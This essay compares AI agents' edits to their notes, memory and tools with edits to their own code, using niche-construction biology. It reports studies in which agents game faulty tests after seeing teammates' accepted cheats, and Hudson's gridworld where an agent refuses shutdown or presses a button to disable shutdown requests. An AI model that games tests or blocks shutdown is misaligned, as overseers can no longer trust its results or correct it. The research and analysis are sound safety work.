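Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The result was similar for the other OpenAI models, but not for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which could see an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

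Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted cheat may act as permission, by showing agents what the system tolerates, or it may show them a method they would not otherwise have found. There is evidence for both. Among agents working alone with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after being told only that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and were not told this. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. But permission cannot explain all of the cheating, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

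On either explanation, the agent has learned something about its situation and may want the same thing as before, perhaps to get its code accepted. The experiments on new problems come closer to testing for a lasting change. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, even though the file for that problem was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the influence therefore depended on the conversation rather than the notes.

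Vaid also showed agents the same cheat attributed to different sources. Agents copied it slightly less often when it was presented as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) than when it was presented as a teammate's work (all 84).

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

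Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment where agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating has also spread in less controlled settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a library of accepted proofs in which agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. It is hard to tell from such incidents whether seeing others cheat leads agents to cheat. As the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out,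 agents that come across others' cheating may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### A sham control for changes to the environment

When an agent alters its surroundings, it also spends time or energy doing so, and either the change or the effort could affect what happens next. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) separates these two effects in simulated evolution. The agents live on a grid of reacting chemicals, where they can move, stay idle or release a chemical of their own. No score decides which agents reproduce, but an agent whose genome needs too much energy to run cannot survive.

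Sharma tested whether releasing the chemical would lead the agents to evolve more complex behaviour by comparing two conditions. In the real condition, an agent used 0.05 units of energy and the chemical appeared around it. In the sham condition, the agent ran the same code and used the same energy, but the program did not add the chemical to the grid. Any difference between the conditions must come from the altered environment rather than the effort of altering it.

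Each condition had ten runs of 50,000 generations. The chemical reached an average level of 0.48 in the real condition and stayed at zero in the sham one, so the control worked as intended. The agents' behaviour did not differ between conditions. Its complexity scored 0.068 in both, and its variety across the population did not grow in either.

This shows that one kind of niche construction did not make one kind of simulated agent more complex. Sharma suggests that the agents' simple genomes limited how complex they could become, and reports early signs of growth with more flexible genomes. Another possible explanation is that the agents could not sense the chemical they release, and so had little opportunity to respond to it. The paper lists only the two background chemicals and the agents' own energy as things they can sense.

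The design could be more useful than the result. Suppose researchers let the workshop agent write notes after each job. In the real condition, the notes are saved to a file. In the sham condition, the agent writes them but the file stays blank. Each day would start with a new session so that the agent couldn't reread its notes in the conversation. If the agent's conduct drifted only in the real condition, the saved notes would probably be the main cause, but if it drifted in both, they could not be.

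A blank file might change an agent's behavior because the agent would detect that its notes were missing. Researchers could add a third condition in which the agent finds notes of the same length on an unrelated subject. The same three conditions would help explain why the coding agent's refusals fell, by separating the effect of what it had learned from the effect of a longer prompt.

### Telling a new goal from a new habit

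Even a perfect control of this kind would show only that notes had changed an agent's conduct. None of these studies includes a test that could distinguish a changed final goal from a changed habit or new information. For example, after the customer-service agent has begun to give refunds too freely, researchers could truthfully tell it that refunds no longer affect its ratings. In a separate test, they could remove its ability to issue refunds.

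| What the memory changed | When refunds stop affecting ratings | When the agent cannot issue refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Its information about what earns high ratings | It stops giving needless refunds | It looks for other ways to earn high ratings |
| Its habits | It goes on giving refunds, at least for a while | It does nothing in their place |
| Its final goal, which is now to give customers money | It goes on giving refunds | It looks for other ways to give customers money |

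A real agent might have changed in more than one of these ways, and the existing results give only hints about which. When a warning or news of an audit partly restores good conduct, information was probably part of the cause. Any bad conduct that remains could come from habit, from trusting the record more than the warning, or from a new goal.

The studies also do not compare a change inside an agent with the same change outside it. Shao and colleagues tested both retraining and memory, but with different models, lessons and measures. For a fairer comparison, researchers could teach two copies of one model to give needless refunds, one through its weights and the other through its notes, until both did so equally often. They could then correct the lesson and see which copy recovered.

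These researchers also did not ask an agent to predict how an edit would change its later behavior and then let it decide whether to make the edit. The proofs about self-modification concern that choice. The OpenClaw agents could decide whether to rewrite their instructions, but nobody checked whether they foresaw how the new instructions would change their behavior.

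## Which environment changes need the same checks as self-changes

Suppose again that the workshop agent can edit its own code. Before changing a line, it saves a backup, tries the new version on scrap metal and asks for the owner's approval, in addition to calculating the edit's consequences as usual. It also has to decide whether to run the same checks before it writes a note, resets the gauge or moves a bin.

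An agent could check every change to its environment the way it checks changes to itself. It could treat them all as ordinary actions and rely on the calculation it uses to choose any action. Or it could check only the changes that last, that it will later rely on, and that could make it act worse, judged by its present goal.

### Checking every change

Even if an agent's code stays the same, whether it cuts good pins depends on whether the note beside it is true. If the agent guards its code only because code affects what it does later, it has the same reason to guard anything else with that effect. Likavčan (2026) gives a philosophical version of this view in *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, a paper on how to recognise life and technology on other planets. Likavčan argues that organisms and environments shape each other, so neither comes first, and that what makes up a niche-constructing system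 extends across both, which would mean that nothing in the workshop is merely outside the agent.

Checking every change to the environment would mean checking every action, because every action has some effect on it. Each cut leaves metal on the floor and wears the blade a little. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the owner needs five minutes to approve each one, approving one day's actions would take more than 83 hours. The checks would need checks too, because saving a backup alters a disk and asking the owner takes up the owner's time. Exempting the checks would mean accepting that some changes to the environment don't need checking.

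Judging every change by the same calculation, without backups or approvals, amounts to treating changes to the environment as ordinary actions. A defender might reasonably reply that the agent need do no more than this, but that would drop the special checks.

An agent that guarded its surroundings as it guards its goals would also get in people's way. Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal. If the workshop agent resisted changes to its tools in the same way, it would try to stop an inspector from recalibrating the gauge.

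*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. When the researchers penalised the agent for departures from the restaurant's starting state, it took the dish off the belt, which stopped the customer from eating it.

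As one remedy, they considered comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The customer eats the dish either way, so the agent isn't penalized for it. The workshop agent could follow the same principle by checking its own edits and leaving the owner's alone, but it would still have to be wary of a line that a stranger had slipped into the notes. Hudson handles a similar problem by having agents accept changes only through designated channels, which would let the owner recalibrate the gauge without requiring the agent to trust everyone.

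### Leaving changes to the ordinary calculation

An agent that correctly predicts its own behavior has already accounted for a note's effects, so asking the owner would take time without improving the choice.

This argument also applies to the agent's code, since the theorem about realistic agents implies that an agent with perfect forecasts needs no special checks there either. Backups and trial runs guard against wrong forecasts, so anyone who would check code but never notes must show that mistakes about notes are rarer, less harmful or easier to reverse. Changes to the environment often have these advantages. For example, an agent that puts a bin in a bad place can see the problem and move the bin back in a minute. But a change does not have any of these advantages simply because it is outside the agent.

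An agent could also use its surroundings to get round a ban on editing its code, as in Omohundro's example of new instructions layered on top of locked code. In a language model, a note can have much the same effect as an internal edit. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it reads. But *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any one input, a model gives the same output after reading a piece of text as it would without the text but with slightly different weights.

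The proof concerns a part of the model that combines the current word with the text before it and then multiplies the result by some weights. If A is the combined result and W the weights, the change ΔW that could replace a note satisfies

(W + ΔW) × A(without the note) = W × A(with the note)

In a real model, A is a long list of numbers and W is a grid of them, but single numbers show the idea. Suppose W is 4 and the note raises A from 2 to 3. The product rises from 8 to 12. Without the note, the model would need a weight of 6 to get 12. For another word, the note might raise A from 5 to 6, which makes the product 24. Without the note, the model would need a weight of 4.8 to get 24. The note is therefore equivalent to a different weight change for each word.

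The theorem shows that a note acts like some change to the weights, but not that an agent could find a note to imitate any change it liked. Omohundro's argument comes closer to showing this, at least for an agent that can carry out whatever program it writes down. A note is also easier to undo than retraining. These points support checking influential notes, but they don't make every note as serious as a self-change.

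Hudson gives an example in which a rule that covers only an agent's own responses leads it to change its surroundings. An agent on a grid wants to reach a target but must cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. With no rule in place, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down if asked. If its designers forbid refusal, it presses the button first. They could also forbid pressing the button, but Hudson argues that designers cannot list every way of blocking a request, and that an agent may notice some they missed.

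Hudson proposes removing the agent's motive to protect its goal. The designers let the agent refuse without penalty, so it has no reason to spend time on the button. They then reward each action with what it would have been worth had the agent refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. Suppose the direct route is worth 10, the detour to press the button 9, and the bonus 0.1. An agent that accepts earns 10.1 by the direct route and 9.1 by the detour. Because the agent considers only the reward for its current action, it gains nothing by protecting its future goal. This could save designers from checking many possible tricks, but it would not help with an agent that writes down something false that it believes.

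### Checking some changes

On the selective approach, the care an agent takes over a change depends on what the change could do, whether it is to the agent or to its environment. A sum on scrap paper that will be thrown out tonight does not last. A wall calendar lasts, but the agent may never consult it. Moving the lathe away from the stockroom affects the agent every day, but usually only by giving it a new errand. The same conditions apply to the agent's code, where a comment that no routine reads needs no more care than a calendar the agent never consults.

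How long a change lasts can matter as much as how strong it is. *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulates organisms that alter the places they live in, with half of each alteration surviving into the next generation. A change of size 1 therefore has effects of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. If nine-tenths survived each time, the effects would add up to 10. Two false notes that do equal harm on the first day could likewise differ fivefold in total harm if one lasts longer.

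The main objection is that an agent may not foresee what it will rely on. No one designed the simulated agents to use a path as memory, but they did. A note can also come to cover more than the agent intended. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how revising a memory can turn a lesson from one episode into a rule for a whole class of tasks. In the workshop, a remark about one batch of steel could become a rule about all steel. A check made when the agent wrote the remark would not cover this wider use.

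The agent also has to use its existing notes and gauge to decide which changes are risky. If either is already wrong, the agent may skip checks it needs. Some checks must therefore rely on something the agent's records cannot distort, such as the owner's judgement or a steel block of known width.

Even so, checking selectively looks better than the alternatives. The ordinary calculation depends on the same forecasts and has no safeguard when they are wrong. Checking everything removes the need to forecast which changes matter, but it would take more resources than anyone has.

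### What biology adds

Each position can draw on the dispute over niche construction. The sceptics among Scott-Phillips and colleagues hold that niche construction causes natural selection in the same way as a change in climate, and so doesn't need its own category. The matching claim about agents is that a note affects behaviour just as any other observation does. The agent reads the line and applies its policy, whether it wrote the line itself or a customer did. This supports treating the edit as an ordinary action. But the argument only classifies causes, and a biologist who puts a beaver's dam in the same category as a landslide could still have reasons to watch the dam more closely.

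The advocate replied that organisms alter their surroundings in consistent ways, and that the effects build up. An agent's mistakes can build up for the same reason. Suppose the workshop agent adjusts its gauge every week, adding an error of 0.001 millimetres each time. After ten weeks, the errors will typically add up to about 0.003 millimetres if their directions are random, but to 0.01 millimetres, the whole tolerance on a pin, if they are all in the same direction. So an agent's repeated edits deserve closer attention than random accidents of the same size, although a monthly inspection might work as well as checking every edit.

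The three criteria that Matthews and colleagues proposed for niche construction translate fairly directly into questions for an agent.

| Criterion in biology | Question for an agent |
|---|---|
| An organism significantly changes its environment | Will the change last until the agent meets it again? |
| The change alters selection pressures on some organism | Will this agent, or another, rely on what is different? |
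| A population evolves in response | Could later conduct differ because of the change? |
| No counterpart | Could that conduct be worse by the agent's present goal? |

Biologists can wait to see whether a population evolves, but an agent has to decide whether to check an edit before seeing what the edit does.

A broad definition of niche construction need not mean checking every change. In *An introduction to niche construction theory*, Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) leave it to researchers to judge whether a change is large, lasting and influential enough to affect selection.

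Judgements about which environment changes matter can be wrong. Laland and colleagues point out that a beaver's dung might matter as well as its dam, although the dam's importance is far more obvious. An agent could similarly overlook a by-product of its work, such as a log file that a later version will read.

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), apply the biological term "niche constructors" to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, because these agents reshape the software they work on and so change what they can do there later. They distinguish this from a system that modifies its own architecture and objectives in a closed loop of self-improvement. They judged that AI had not yet crossed that boundary but seemed to be getting closer.

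The boundary between changing the environment and changing the self is harder to draw than this suggests. Their examples of niche constructors include agents on OpenClaw, which keeps an agent's core instructions in an editable text file. An agent that rewrites this file is changing something in its operating environment, but it may also be changing its own objectives, because the file contains its instructions. The distinction is still useful, because most files a coding agent edits have nothing to do with its own instructions. But designers who rely on it need to check what each file does, not just where it is stored.

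### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

An AI agent that starts each session with an empty conversation inherits only what earlier sessions left in its surroundings. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) simulated a comparable case in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. Two types of unit, A and B, appeared in small compartments. They did not reproduce, and regular extinctions removed all of them, but A changed its compartment so that the compartment produced more A's later. In one version with unlimited resources, B started with twice A's production rate but could not change its surroundings. After two extinctions, A made up 83 per cent of the units.

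The simulation shows that altered surroundings can carry a tendency forward when nothing else survives, but not that they can preserve a goal, because the units have none. Papale and colleagues say that their word "agent" implies no purpose. They define a unit's fitness as its capacity to raise the share of similar units, and memory as the stability of the mix of types in a population.

Natural selection has no goal either, so a change in the environment can't corrupt one. Fitness is also a poor substitute for a utility function, because something can spread without anyone wanting it. Suppose one of the workshop notes reads "if in doubt, pass the pin". Because the note saves time, the agent keeps it whenever it tidies the file and copies it into new ones. The note would spread even as the quality of the pins fell.

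A population can also survive losses that an individual could not. In Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's simulation, populations with a single habitat suffered mass extinctions when their own changes made conditions too unpredictable, but having many habitats prevented this. An agent that loses its only notes file cannot recover the notes unless it has made a backup.

Agents can plan, unlike the populations in the two-gene models, and this is the difference that matters most for checks. In those models, selection changes direction some generations after building stops, and nothing in the population anticipates it. An agent that expects a delayed effect can choose a date to look for it, or decide against the change. The biology therefore helps to identify which changes might matter, but it cannot determine how much checking an agent should do.

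### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check a change when

chance of harm × loss if the harm happens > cost of the check

The table applies this to four changes, using invented numbers. One day of perfect work has a utility of 1, and each check reduces utility by 0.01.

| Change | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected loss | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a note that the agent follows | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 | Yes |
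| Move a bin | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.0015 | No |
| Rewrite the code that judges pins | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | Yes |
| Reword a comment in the code | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0003 | No |

With a loss of 3, a check is worth making if the chance of harm is greater than about 1 in 300, assuming the check always prevents the harm. If it catches only half the mistakes, it reduces the expected loss from the notes edit by only 0.03, but it is still worth making. It would not be worth making if it caught fewer than one mistake in six.

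The same rule applies to changes to the agent's code and to its surroundings, and under it one change of each kind needs checking. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the agent can often tell that one change is many times riskier than another. It can also apply the rule to a whole class of changes instead of assessing each one separately.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, scores the parts of an agent in a related way:

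score = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

A high score means that a part is hard to govern. With values between 0 and 1 that Tallam chose for illustration rather than measured, memory scores 0.61 and the model's weights score 0.90. A text file that describes the agent's character changes more often than either but scores only 0.02, because people can easily read it and restore an old version. Memory scores much closer to the weights than to the character file. The file's low score assumes that restoring the text largely undoes the damage.

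### The notes file and the gauge

By this rule, the workshop agent should check an edit to any note it will follow on later jobs, but not a sum it needs only today. For the note about swelling steel, a few trial cuts might be enough. The agent could also record where the note came from and which steel it covers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends that agents keep such records of origin, along with whatever they need to undo an edit. In its example, a user who likes automatic reminders later asks to pause them while travelling. The agent can keep the older memory as history and apply the newer one only during the trip.

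Designers still have few methods to choose from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents whose memory and other state persist, finds that researchers have worked more on how agents store and retrieve information than on how to govern or repair it. Serious work on governance began only in 2025.

Undoing an edit may not undo its effects. Tallam gave an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that emphasised decisive answers. The agent stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five difficult problems showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the careful description and no memories, 7.0 after the edit, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68 per cent of the change remained.

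The agent may only have learned what its users liked, so the result does not show that it had a new goal. A follow-up compared the answers of two other models directly and also found that they stayed far from the original answers after Tallam restored the description. But the memories in that test were 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, written in advance and with no trace of the edit, so the follow-up shows only that extra text changes a model's answers. The first experiment still suggests that an agent deleting a false note should also check whatever else it wrote while it believed the note.

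The gauge needs a check for a different reason: a bad setting can hide its own effects. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of resetting the gauge wrongly, and a wrong setting costs 0.5 a day. If the agent learns of the error only when customers complain 20 days later, the loss is 10 and the expected loss is 0.1, ten times the cost of a check. If a second gauge would reveal the error after one day, the expected loss is only 0.005, half the cost of a check, so the agent can skip the check. This works only if the agent compares the two gauges and does not adjust one to match the other.

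These figures apply to an agent that wants good pins. If the agent wants only good readings, checks chosen according to its present goal will not catch a gauge that makes pins look better than they are, and the owner may need to inspect the gauge in person.

### How a delayed effect can change the verdict on the layout

According to the table, moving a bin needs no check, but the table covers only immediate harm. Suppose the agent moves the bin of finished pins next to the bin of unfinished ones to save a few steps. Until now, it has written down its progress every evening, but with both bins in view, it gradually stops. A month later, a cleaner swaps the bins, and the agent ships the unfinished pins because the bins' positions are its only record.

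If the chance of such a mistake is 0.01 and the loss is again 3, the delayed harm adds 0.03 to the original expected loss of 0.0015. The total, 0.0315, is more than three times the loss from running a check, so the check is now worth running.

Discounting could hide this loss, as with the lathe that breaks on day 67. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, the total falls to about 0.003, and the agent would skip the check.

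You can also easily miss a delayed effect if you compare the workshop just before and just after the move. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and one step later the vase is still intact. When the vase reaches the end of the belt, it breaks whether or not the agent does anything at that last step, so a step-by-step comparison never attributes the break to the agent.

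Their solution simulates two futures when the agent acts, one with the vase on the belt and one without, and assumes the agent does nothing more in either. This catches the broken vase but would miss the problem with the bins, because the bins cause harm only if the agent keeps working and trusts their position. To catch that problem, the workshop agent would also have to predict its own later behavior, including habits it has not yet formed.

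It may be easier to check when the agent begins to rely on the layout. Moving the bin did little harm while the agent kept its evening notes, and giving up the notes was the change that most needed a check. But the agent might stop taking notes without deciding to, and so never notice the right moment to check. It could instead review the layout once a month and ask what it would get wrong if somebody moved things around. If each review meant a loss of 0.01 and covered twenty small changes, the loss per change would be 0.0005, which is less than even the immediate risk of moving the bin.
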